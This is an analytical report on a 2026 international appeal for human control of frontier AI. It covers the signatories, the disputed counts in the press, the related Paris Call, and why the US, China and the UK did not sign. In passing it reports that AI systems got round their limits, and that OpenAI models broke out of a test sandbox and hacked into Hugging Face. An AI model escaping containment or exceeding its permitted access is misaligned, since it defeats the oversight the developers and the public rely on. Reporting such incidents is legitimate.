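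The principle that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control was broad enough for all these signatories to accept, but it leaves open which humans should have control. A Danish official may think of courts, a free press and independent experts, while an official in an authoritarian state may think of the security services. Both could accept the principle without changing how they govern. A text that specified democratic accountability would probably have had several fewer signatories.

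### What the signatories said

The launch list has no comments or reservations next to the names. The Finnish release quotes only Stubb and Støre, so the other 20 names appeared without individual explanations.

Stubb's argument differs slightly between the Norwegian and Finnish versions. In the Norwegian version, reported by Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, he said AI would be the most important technology in human history, and that the alternatives to cooperation were to compete or to slow development down. In the Finnish release, he called AI one of humanity's greatest technological changes, and the alternatives were to compete or to withdraw, which sounds more like giving up on the technology than slowing it down. The difference may just be loose translation, but the Norwegian wording is closer to the debate about pace that the AI companies' own executives had started.

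Støre said that he and several other leaders were now making it clear that the most advanced models needed better control, which required political action and clear expectations of the technology companies. He also wanted to prevent people from using AI to do great harm, a somewhat different worry from the incidents in the Call, where the AI systems themselves got round their limits. In the Finnish release he also cited AI's benefits, including more competitive companies and better public services. Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, likewise called AI a "fantastic technology" on launch day, but said it needed stronger regulation, which goes further than the Call.

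The main record of Carney's position is Støre's account of their text messages. Støre had asked for Carney's support, and he doesn't report Carney's reasons. Carney's own proposal for a "technology stability" body is better evidence of what he wanted.

The German press soon treated Merz's signature as Germany's. In *KI unter Kontrolle*, an article on the technology site ifun.de, Ben (2026) wrote that Germany and many other states supported the initiative, but noted that its demands were not legally binding. Taz reported that the leaders wanted "binding standards", although the Call mentions only common standards.

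Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul's position was closer to taz's version than to the Call's careful wording. ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026), published on 26 September, reported that he had criticised AI companies' voluntary commitments during an appearance at the UN. He wanted companies to test models before releasing them and security flaws to be reported, both of which the Call also requests. His objection to voluntary commitments suggests that he would read "mandatory" in the Call as a legal duty. ntv's heading described him as favouring worldwide requirements, and its summary noted that US President Donald Trump had rejected stricter regulation shortly before.

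A month later, the German government was expanding its ability to analyse and assess advanced AI models independently, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), a parliamentary news notice dated 27 October. The government was also working for common safety standards and saw a need for more research. This closely matches the Call's requests for independent evaluation and shared standards, but it doesn't prove that the Call had an effect, since a government that already had such plans would have found the text easy to endorse.

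Merz himself spoke in broader terms at the federal government's digital summit. In *Merz*, a 3 November report on the website of the CDU, the chancellor's party, Kerl (2026) wrote that Merz's central message was that AI must be guided by human values. The Call's principle is human control, which is a different requirement, though Merz may well want both. An AI system could in theory act on admirable values and still be impossible to correct or switch off, and a system under perfect control could serve an owner with terrible values.

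## Who joined after the launch, and did any name disappear?

France, Austria, Luxembourg and Romania joined within three days of the launch, according to a list that the Japanese news site Gigazine published on 24 September 2026. Bahrain and Denmark, which were on the launch list, were missing from Gigazine's list, most likely because of a copying mistake. There is no sign that any other government joined between then and early December.

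### An open invitation

The initiators expected more names from the start. The President of the Republic of Finland added the line "The statement remains open for endorsement from leaders of other countries" below the last signatory. The President also wrote in the Finnish press release that 22 leaders had joined "so far".

The invitation has no closing date or conditions, and doesn't explain how to join. It is addressed to leaders, so companies and campaign groups can't endorse the Call. A foreign minister's name was enough at the launch, so a government could presumably still join without its president or prime minister. Taken literally, the invitation's phrase "other countries" also excludes the heads of international organisations, although von der Leyen was already on the list.

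The Call has no depositary, the government or organisation that normally keeps a treaty's original and records the date on which each state joins. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands each put the text on a government website, and the pages changed as names came in. The launch list has no dates, so the best way to work out when a country joined is to compare lists and news reports from different days. The three governments may have updated their pages at different times, so their lists could have differed on the same day.

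The call has no procedure for leaving either. A government that changed its mind would probably ask Norway or Finland to delete its name, and readers would notice only if they had an older copy. A missing name could therefore just as well be an accidental omission as a withdrawal.

### France goes from absent to listed

On 22 September Stanciuc named France among the big AI powers that had not signed. A day later the French IT news site Le Monde Informatique put France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. It called the absence particularly visible because Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had all joined. It also said France had not signed "for now" and warned readers not to mistake a missing signature for opposition. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, had not commented.

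Gigazine included France the next day. France therefore joined between 21 and 24 September, probably towards the end of that period. We can't narrow the date to 23 or 24 September because the earlier reports may have relied on old lists. Le Monde Informatique used the list published at the launch, so it could have missed a newer version, and Stanciuc was writing about the Dutch government's copy, which may not have been up to date.

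There is no public explanation for the delay. France almost certainly knew about the plan. Its foreign minister had been in Rovaniemi, and Zeff and colleagues saw the texts between Macron, Carney and Støre as signs of "an emerging alliance".

French officials may have needed longer to approve the text. Or Macron may have wanted to keep some distance from a Nordic initiative while France had one of its own at the UN Security Council, which met on AI on 23 September. The dates would fit, but this is speculation. A delay of at most three days doesn't suggest strong objections.

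### Austria, Luxembourg and Romania

Much less is known about the other three, because their absence received little attention and there are no reports like the French ones to narrow down the date. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, had been in Rovaniemi, so Romania is the least surprising of the three. Lithuania's president was there too, but Lithuania was still missing from Gigazine's list.

The four additions are very likely genuine, although a news site's list is weaker evidence than an announcement from the government concerned. Gigazine is unlikely to have invented four countries, and all four are EU members with good reasons to support a mild text that Germany and the president of the Commission had already endorsed. The signatory for each country is still unconfirmed and could have been a president, a head of government or a foreign minister.

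France matters far more than the other three. It was the first permanent member of the Security Council and the third G7 country to back the Call. As chair of the G7, it was well placed to raise the issue there. Unlike most of the launch countries, France has a leading AI developer, Mistral AI.

The additions also raised the number of EU member states supporting the Call in their own right from eight to twelve, out of 27, and their share of the EU's population from 38 percent to nearly 60. Both figures are still a little below what an ordinary Council decision requires.

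Outside Europe nothing changed. The list became more European, with 15 of 24 countries on the continent if Bahrain and Denmark still count.

### Did Bahrain and Denmark withdraw?

There is no evidence that Bahrain or Denmark withdrew its support. Gigazine's list had 22 countries, which equals the 20 launch countries minus Bahrain and Denmark, plus the four newcomers. There were also 22 names at launch, so anyone who compared only the totals would have seen no change.

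Gigazine might have left out Denmark and Bahrain on purpose, but a rule of listing only countries whose top leader had signed wouldn't explain it. Frederiksen signed as Denmark's prime minister, and Gigazine listed Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which signed through their foreign ministers, as Bahrain did.

Bahrain and Denmark both held elected seats on the Security Council, which was about to discuss AI. A government might prefer not to be tied to an outside appeal during such a debate, but Latvia, which also had a seat, stayed on the list, and France, a permanent member, joined that week.

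A copying mistake is more likely. After the three Nordic names at the top, the launch list continues with Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark and Estonia. The two missing countries, Bahrain and Denmark, are listed on either side of Canada, close to where an editor would have had to insert Austria. Someone copying, translating or rearranging that part of the list could easily have dropped two lines. The mistake may have been Gigazine's or already in the version it used.

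Bahrain's later conduct supports this explanation. On 9 November it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which lists the Finnish and Norwegian Call among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Bahrain would have been unlikely to endorse that praise if it had quietly left the Call seven weeks earlier.

The evidence on Denmark is weaker. Le Monde Informatique still named it among the supporters on 23 September, but apparently took the name from the launch list. Denmark did not sign the Paris Call, but neither did most other supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call. If Denmark had withdrawn from an appeal started by two Nordic neighbours after only three days, Norwegian or Danish journalists would probably have noticed. Both countries should therefore count as signatories unless better evidence turns up.

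### The latest list

The launch list of 21 September is the last version that has a certain date and gives every signatory's name and office. Gigazine's list of 24 September is the latest dated list of countries. Together, the two lists include the European Commission and 24 countries, which are the 20 from the launch plus Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania.

There is no sign of further endorsements in October, November or early December. A small country could have joined without anyone reporting it, because adding a name to a web page doesn't require an announcement. France's absence had made the news, so another major country's endorsement probably would have too.

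Governments may also have had less reason to join the Call once the leaders left New York. It was widely discussed during the high-level week, but by November, leaders who wanted to show concern about frontier AI could sign a newer declaration that involved the heads of AI companies.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, has a similar name but is a separate declaration with its own text and signatories, including companies. Macron hosted the meeting where participants agreed on it, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. He said on X that he had brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*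 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The biggest difference is that the Call asks others to act, while those who signed the Paris Call made commitments of their own. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise goes further than the Call does.

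Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, such as company employees who want to report a serious risk without losing their jobs. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help countries with few experts.

Other parts are weaker. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", whereas the Call asks for it without that condition. The Paris Call also doesn't propose an international institution; its closest proposal is to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

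#### Two lists of signatories

Different lists give different numbers of governments behind the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the declaration is still open and "being updated".

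A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed the same six countries plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed only nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI was missing, and it left out the civil society groups.

The three extra governments are probably late additions, since the Dutch list is newer and comes from a government that signed. Stanciuc still counted six countries that evening, perhaps from an earlier version.

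The wording of the published versions also differed slightly. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where the signatories wanted quick results, but the Canadian version doesn't. Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

A government's list also gained names and lost one, Sakana AI, within a day. Nobody has reported that Sakana AI withdrew. Its disappearance makes a copying mistake in Gigazine's list more believable.

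#### Which governments backed both?

Six governments supported both texts. For France, the evidence on the September Call is Gigazine's list.

| Government | The Call | The Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Launch list | Both lists |
| Canada | Launch list | Both lists |
| Finland | Launch list | Both lists |
| France | Gigazine, 24 September | Both lists |
| Netherlands | Launch list | Both lists |
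| Norway | Launch list | Both lists |
| Japan | No known endorsement | Dutch list only |
| Sierra Leone | No known endorsement | Dutch list only |
| United Kingdom | No known endorsement | Dutch list only |

Both of the Call's initiators were among the six, so they evidently didn't see Macron's declaration as a rival. But 18 of the Call's 24 countries, including Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, were on neither Paris list, and neither was the European Commission. They may have objected to the firmer commitments, been absent from the meeting or lacked time to approve the text.

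Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call, but that did not make them signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian Call. The Paris text lists the Finnish and Norwegian Call among earlier efforts, alongside the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. By signing the Paris text, a government acknowledged the earlier Call as useful groundwork but did not endorse its three requests.

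Three days later, on 12 November, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced an AI partnership aboard a British aircraft carrier in Oslo. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reported that AI Norway, a national hub within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, would seek to work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models. The two countries also planned to coordinate on international standards and explore joint work on overseeing advanced AI.

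The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains much that resembles the Call's requests, and Norway initiated the Call with Finland. But the joint statement doesn't make Britain a signatory to the Call. It is a separate bilateral document that also covers computing power and defence and, like the Call, is non-binding.

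## Why did reports count 20, 21 or 22?

Reports gave different totals because the launch list has 22 names but only 20 countries. Two people signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which isn't a country. Counting every name gives 22, adjusting for one of these facts gives 21, and adjusting for both gives 20. More countries joined within three days, so launch-day totals were soon out of date.

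### The arithmetic

The President of the Republic of Finland published the launch list without a total, so anyone who wanted a number had to count the names. The list names 22 people. Removing von der Leyen leaves 21 national leaders and ministers. They represent 20 countries, because Stubb and Orpo are both from Finland. Adding the Commission to the 20 countries gives 21 participants.

So 21 can be either the number of people who signed for a country or the number of countries plus the Commission. The totals match by coincidence, because Finland has one extra name and the Commission has one name.

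| | Commission included | Commission left out |
|---|---|---|
| Finland counted twice | 22 | 21 |
| Finland counted once | 21 | 20 |

Neither 21 is a number of countries. "21 countries" is therefore wrong for the launch list, however a reporter arrived at it.

An error of one hardly changes the Call's political weight, but it can mislead anyone following the list through press reports. Someone who read "21 countries" on 22 September and "22 countries" on 24 September would conclude that one country had joined in between. By 24 September, four had joined since the launch.

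Taz's total of 18 heads of state and government has the same complication, because those 18 people come from only 17 countries.

### The official total

The Finnish press release from the President of the Republic of Finland went online at 18:00 Norwegian time, six minutes after the list. It gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Both numbers are right, but they fit together only if von der Leyen is one of the leaders, because without her there would be 21. Since she signed for the Commission, one of the 22 leaders does not represent any of the 20 countries. (Von der Leyen is German, so the phrase is literally true of the signatories' nationalities, but that is presumably not what the president's office meant.)

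The release then lists everyone who had joined, with the Commission between Ireland and Germany. The sentence includes Finland, Norway, 18 other countries and the Commission, 21 entries in all. A reporter who counted the entries and ignored the total just above them could easily have written "21 countries". The office also published the release in Swedish and English, so foreign newsrooms could have worked from it too.

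The first Norwegian reports gave no total. NTB's story in Digi.no mentioned leaders of "a number of" EU countries, named von der Leyen separately and listed some of the other countries. Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas wrote that leaders from all over the world had joined, and printed the names. Both stories appeared before the Finnish release, so their writers had no official Finnish total to copy. NRK updated its article at 18:16, after the release, but didn't add a total.

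### The published counts

Foreign reports from the following days were less cautious. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site The Hague Insider, is the oddest example because its headline and web address give different numbers. The table shows the main published counts and how certain the explanation for each is.

| Source | Date | Published count | Explanation | Certainty |
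|---|---|---|---|---|
| President of the Republic of Finland | 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries | Correct, with von der Leyen among the leaders | Certain |
| AFP in The Jakarta Post | 22 September | Leaders of more than 20 countries | Different unit: a count of people became a count of countries | Likely |
| The Hague Insider, web address | 22 September | 22 countries | Every name counted as a country, or a later list with the Commission counted as a country | Open |
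| The Hague Insider, headline | 22 September | 21 countries | Finland counted twice, the Commission counted as a country, or a later list | Open |
| Stanciuc in The Next Web | 22 September | 21 countries plus the Commission | Finland counted twice, or a later list | Open |
| Hindustan Times | 23 September | Over 20 leaders | Correct, because the unit is people | Certain |
| Gigazine | 24 September | 22 countries plus the Commission | Later list, with two launch countries missing | Certain |

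Gigazine's total is certain to come from a later list because it includes the four countries that joined after the launch.

### More than 20 leaders, or more than 20 countries?

Hindustan Times correctly wrote of "over 20 leaders", since the launch list had 22. AFP's summary in The Jakarta Post has "leaders of more than 20 countries", which is wrong because the list covered exactly 20 countries.

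Most likely, someone at AFP started from 22 leaders, assumed that each came from a different country, and rounded the number to "more than 20". AFP could also have reached 21 by counting Finland twice or by treating the Commission as a country, which would also fit "more than 20".

A new signatory is a less convincing explanation. The article went online at 07:34 Jakarta time on 22 September, less than nine hours after the Finnish president's office had posted the list. A country could have joined in that time, but there is no report that one did. By 24 September, more than 20 countries had signed, so AFP's "more than 20 countries" looks correct when checked against a newer list.

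### The 21 above a 22

The Hague Insider gives 21 countries in its headline and summary, but the article's web address begins with "22-countries". Publishing software usually builds the address from an article's first headline and keeps it when an editor changes the headline later, so the first headline probably had 22. The address also has "ahead of" the UN General Assembly where the headline has "at", which is another sign that somebody rewrote the headline.

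The page last changed three minutes after publication. An editor may have corrected the number then, although the correction could also have come before publication.

The launch list has 22 names, but one is the Commission, which isn't a country, and Finland appears twice. The count probably changed from 22 to 21 because the writer first counted every name and then someone corrected only one of these errors. Correcting both gives 20.

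If a 21st country had joined by then, the correction was complete, because there would have been 21 countries, or 22 participants including the Commission. The two numbers alone can't show which list the site used. The headline is also an imprecise description of the list, since it names Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia but leaves out North America, where Canada is.

### The Next Web's 21 countries

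Stanciuc counted 21 countries and mentioned the Commission separately, both in the article's summary and in its first sentence, so the Commission can't be the 21st country. Either Stanciuc counted Finland twice, or another country had joined by the time the Dutch government published its copy of the Call on 22 September.

Counting Finland twice is the simpler explanation, because it requires only one mistake and no new signatory that everybody else failed to report. Von der Leyen's line is the only one on the launch list that doesn't end with the name of a country, so it is easy to spot and subtract. But Stanciuc had noticed the two Finnish names, since the article describes Støre at the head of the list, with Finland's president and prime minister next. That makes the mistake a little harder to believe, though someone could know this and still subtract only one from 22.

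A later list is plausible because four countries joined within three days of the launch, and one of them may well have joined on the first day. That country would have been Austria, Luxembourg or Romania, because Stanciuc named France among the countries that had not signed. The Hague Insider also reported 21 countries that day, but the agreement is weak evidence because both outlets are based in the Netherlands and may have used the same Dutch source, or one may have taken the number from the other.

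Another possibility is that the Dutch list of 22 September omitted Bahrain and Denmark, as Gigazine's list of 24 September did, but included three new countries, Austria, Luxembourg and Romania. With 18 of the launch countries, that would make 21. France's endorsement would then have raised the total to the 22 that Gigazine published. This would explain both totals, and why France was missing from the Dutch list but present on Gigazine's. However, it requires three countries to have joined within about a day and the Dutch list to have contained a mistake, and there is no direct evidence of either.

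A copy of the Dutch government's list from 22 September would decide the matter, though the government may have updated the page since. If that day's list has 20 countries, Stanciuc counted Finland twice. If it has 21, the article was right, and The Hague Insider's headline probably was too. If Bahrain and Denmark are missing from it, the mistake in Gigazine's list predates Gigazine's article. Without that copy, The Next Web's number is neither a proven error nor proof that a 21st country had joined by 22 September.

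### Counting at Bletchley and Seoul

Earlier AI declarations also listed the European Union alongside individual countries. *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*, a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, gave the signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration as 28 countries and the European Union, which makes 29 participants.

The count for the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024 followed the same pattern. In a UK government press release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, spoke of "27 nations and the EU", or 28 participants. The number 28 can therefore refer to the countries at Bletchley or to all the participants at Seoul. The 27 nations at Seoul, which included the United States, Japan and Kenya, are also easy to confuse with the EU's 27 member states.

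Both texts were easier to count than the Call because they list countries instead of people. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, both attended the Bletchley summit, but Britain had one entry. Von der Leyen also attended, but the entry was for the European Union. Reporters had to decide only whether to count the EU, and didn't have to check whether any country appeared twice.

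Six EU members, including France and Germany, signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own right, and the usual total counts both them and the EU. It makes sense to count the Call the same way, counting Germany and the other EU members on the list as countries and the Commission as a separate participant.

The Bletchley Declaration has a note saying that its references to countries include international organisations, so a total of 29 countries could be defended by applying that definition strictly. The Call has no such note to justify counting the Commission as its 21st country.

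### A correct wording for 21 September

The usual wording for Bletchley and Seoul works for the Call if "the Commission" replaces "the EU", because von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president. "20 countries and the EU" could suggest that all 27 member states had joined, when only eight had signed for themselves. With the 12 countries from outside the EU, that reading would give a total of 39 countries.

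A headline about the launch can use "20 countries and the European Commission". A full sentence can add the number of people and the date: "On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed the Call." The date matters because the combined lists had 24 countries and the Commission by 24 September.

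## Which leading AI countries did not sign, and what did they say?

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea were not on the launch list, and there is no sign that any of them had endorsed the Call by early December. On 22 September Stanciuc named all of them except South Korea as absent, along with France, which joined within days. There is no record that Støre or Stubb asked any of the six governments to sign, or that any of them declined. None has publicly given a reason for not signing.

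Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the United States and China "both abstained" from supporting the idea, although there was no vote. A missing name doesn't by itself show opposition. All six countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so at that time they did not object in principle to joint statements on frontier AI.

### Why the United States and China matter most

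Companies in the United States and China build the strongest models, and the two countries have most of the computing power needed to train new ones. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. All other countries, including the 24 that endorsed the Call, had about 10 percent between them.

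A government has the most power over a developer whose staff and computers are on its territory. The Trump administration used that power in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks to comply with American export controls, Fortune reported. No signatory could have done that. European regulators can keep a model out of Europe, but they can't stop an American company from training it or using it in the United States.

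One of the incidents that alarmed the signatories happened at an American company. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. American authorities were in a much better position to require stronger sandboxes than Finnish or Norwegian authorities were.

### The United States

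On 22 September, the day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He apparently did not mention the Call. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and that the US Department of Justice would keep a close watch on AI instead.

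Trump had already dismissed the warnings behind the Call. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and two days later Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" on Truth Social. He wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. But as Roytburg noted, Trump also boasted in the same post of his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Amodei. He therefore seems to accept government power over AI developers when his own administration holds it.

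Trump became more willing to talk about AI's risks during the autumn, but there is no sign that he came to support an international body. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

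American practice is closer to the Call than Trump's speeches are. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before its release. A federal testing centre also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This partly meets the Call's first request, for testing and independent evaluation. But the Call asks for mandatory tests, while the June order is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States is furthest from the Call on the proposed international institution.

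### China

Before the Call existed, China had said it was open to international governance of AI. On 15 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the American executives' calls for a slowdown. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo neither backed a slowdown nor dismissed the warnings. He said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own.

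Guo added that China had always supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (28 September 2026) likewise described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, unlike the United States.

China already held this position in October 2023, when its foreign ministry wrote that it supported discussions within the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The Call's third request is very similar to the ministry's statement, so opposition to an international institution is unlikely to be the reason China did not sign.

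Another possibility is that the initiators did not ask China to sign. Chinese officials may also have disliked joining an appeal drafted by two NATO members when they could make the same points in the UN. Chinese diplomats often use Guo's phrase "true multilateralism" to contrast the UN with Western-led groups.

China also has its own organisation to promote. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. George Chen, a consultant quoted by PBS, saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. PBS also reported that China and the United States had agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May. Both governments therefore had ways to discuss AI without the Call.

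### The United Kingdom

Britain's absence is the hardest to interpret as opposition, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham spent the autumn promoting a similar plan. Just before the General Assembly's debate, he told reporters that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement. He thought Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). In his speech on 22 September, he promised to work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

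Burnham's wish to be a broker may explain why he did not sign. He was due to meet Trump on 22 September for the first time as prime minister, and planned to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach to AI. Endorsing an appeal for an international institution the day before would have made that harder. This is a guess, though. Carney also had to deal with Trump, and he reportedly agreed within ten minutes.

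By 30 November the British plan had a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four principles. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
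- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three of the four principles are very close to the Call's demands for human control, incident reports and independent evaluation. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help with the Call's request for wider access to trusted evaluations. The clearest difference is that the principles don't include an international institution.

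Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here" and was moving into a convening role. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham, who evidently still hoped to win over the Americans, borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump and said that using it meant "we are all talking the same language".

The British government wanted an international agreement before it introduced dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its position matters because Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London.

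#### The statement with Norway

Britain also worked directly with signatories. On 13 October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that covers risk information, technical standards and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

Britain's statement with Norway, signed in Oslo on 12 November, is more relevant because Norway co-initiated the Call. The two countries planned to work together on model tests and standards, and to look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could reinforce cooperation in international forums. The Cabinet Office text doesn't name the initiatives, but the obvious candidates are Burnham's G20 plan and the Call.

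If that reading is right, seven weeks after the launch Norway was treating Britain as a partner with a parallel project. But the statement doesn't explain why Britain had not endorsed the Call.

### Japan, India and South Korea

Japan, India and South Korea have made no known statement on the Call, though none of them has a record of avoiding similar texts. Later that autumn, Japan appeared on the Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Call, which also concerned frontier AI. Global Times reported that India and China were among the 61 signatories of an earlier Paris declaration, in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

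Japan, India and Britain might have stayed away to avoid annoying Washington, though membership of the US-led Pax Silica didn't prevent a government from signing. All three belong to it, but so does Australia, which endorsed the Call. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, according to Tanner and colleagues, and three months later the three countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed the Call too. Some governments may have worried about American reactions more than others did. The initiators also had only about eight days to collect names, and may not have reached everyone.

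### Can the Call achieve much without the United States and China?

Malcolm Langford, the Oslo law professor who criticised the Call in September, doubted that it could, because the politicians behind it had no power over American companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argued that Burnham's plan needed the support of both the United States and China. Wolf's *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) had called in June for a "technological disarmament pact" between the two countries.

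A rule that binds only some developers may just move the dangerous work elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, therefore designed an agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, and verification is a key part because the parties don't trust each other. Such an agreement isn't possible among the Call's signatories because they have little frontier training to restrict.

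Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risks, thinks governments can do a great deal without waiting for the United States or China. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he urged every country to license AI systems, make companies liable for harm and shut out those that can't meet basic safety requirements. He welcomed the week's appeals but wanted "practical solutions". The signatories have not agreed to any of these measures, which go well beyond the Call.

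#### Market access

The EU is the best test of Aguirre's argument. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, a market of about 450 million people. Langford's claim that politicians have no power over American companies is therefore too strong, at least as applied to the Commission.

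But the Commission had these powers before von der Leyen endorsed the Call, and they mainly cover models that companies put on the European market. The Act exempts some research and testing before that point, and the threat of losing European customers means little while a company is still testing a model or using it only internally. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the Commission can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

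A ban would also hurt European users. Uppsala University (2026) summarizes a policy memo on the dilemma for mid-sized economies such as Sweden, which would depend on the states that control foreign models if they adopted them, but risk falling behind economically and militarily if they held back. The Commission's threat is credible only if Europe can do without the model for longer than the company can do without Europe. It probably can for a minor chatbot, but I expect the Commission would back down first over a model that European hospitals, banks and armies rely on.

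The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage because its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which frontier developers in the United States depend on. In theory, the Dutch government could restrict exports of the machines until other countries accepted safety rules. There is no sign that it has considered this, and it would be a drastic step against allies so soon after joining Pax Silica.

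#### Common standards

Standards are a more realistic aim, because some developers want them. At the Security Council on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common ways to measure models' capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed global testing standards and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Several signatories have AI safety institutes that could help write such standards, and American companies could follow the standards without Trump's approval.

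The weakness of voluntary standards is that companies can stop following them when compliance puts them at a disadvantage, for instance when a failed test would delay a release and a rival is about to launch. The signatories could make the standards compulsory in their own markets, but then the limits of market access apply again.

#### A frontier model of their own

On 22 September, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an open-source frontier model, saying nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a similar case. It estimates that European and other countries could probably gather enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take far more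 investment.

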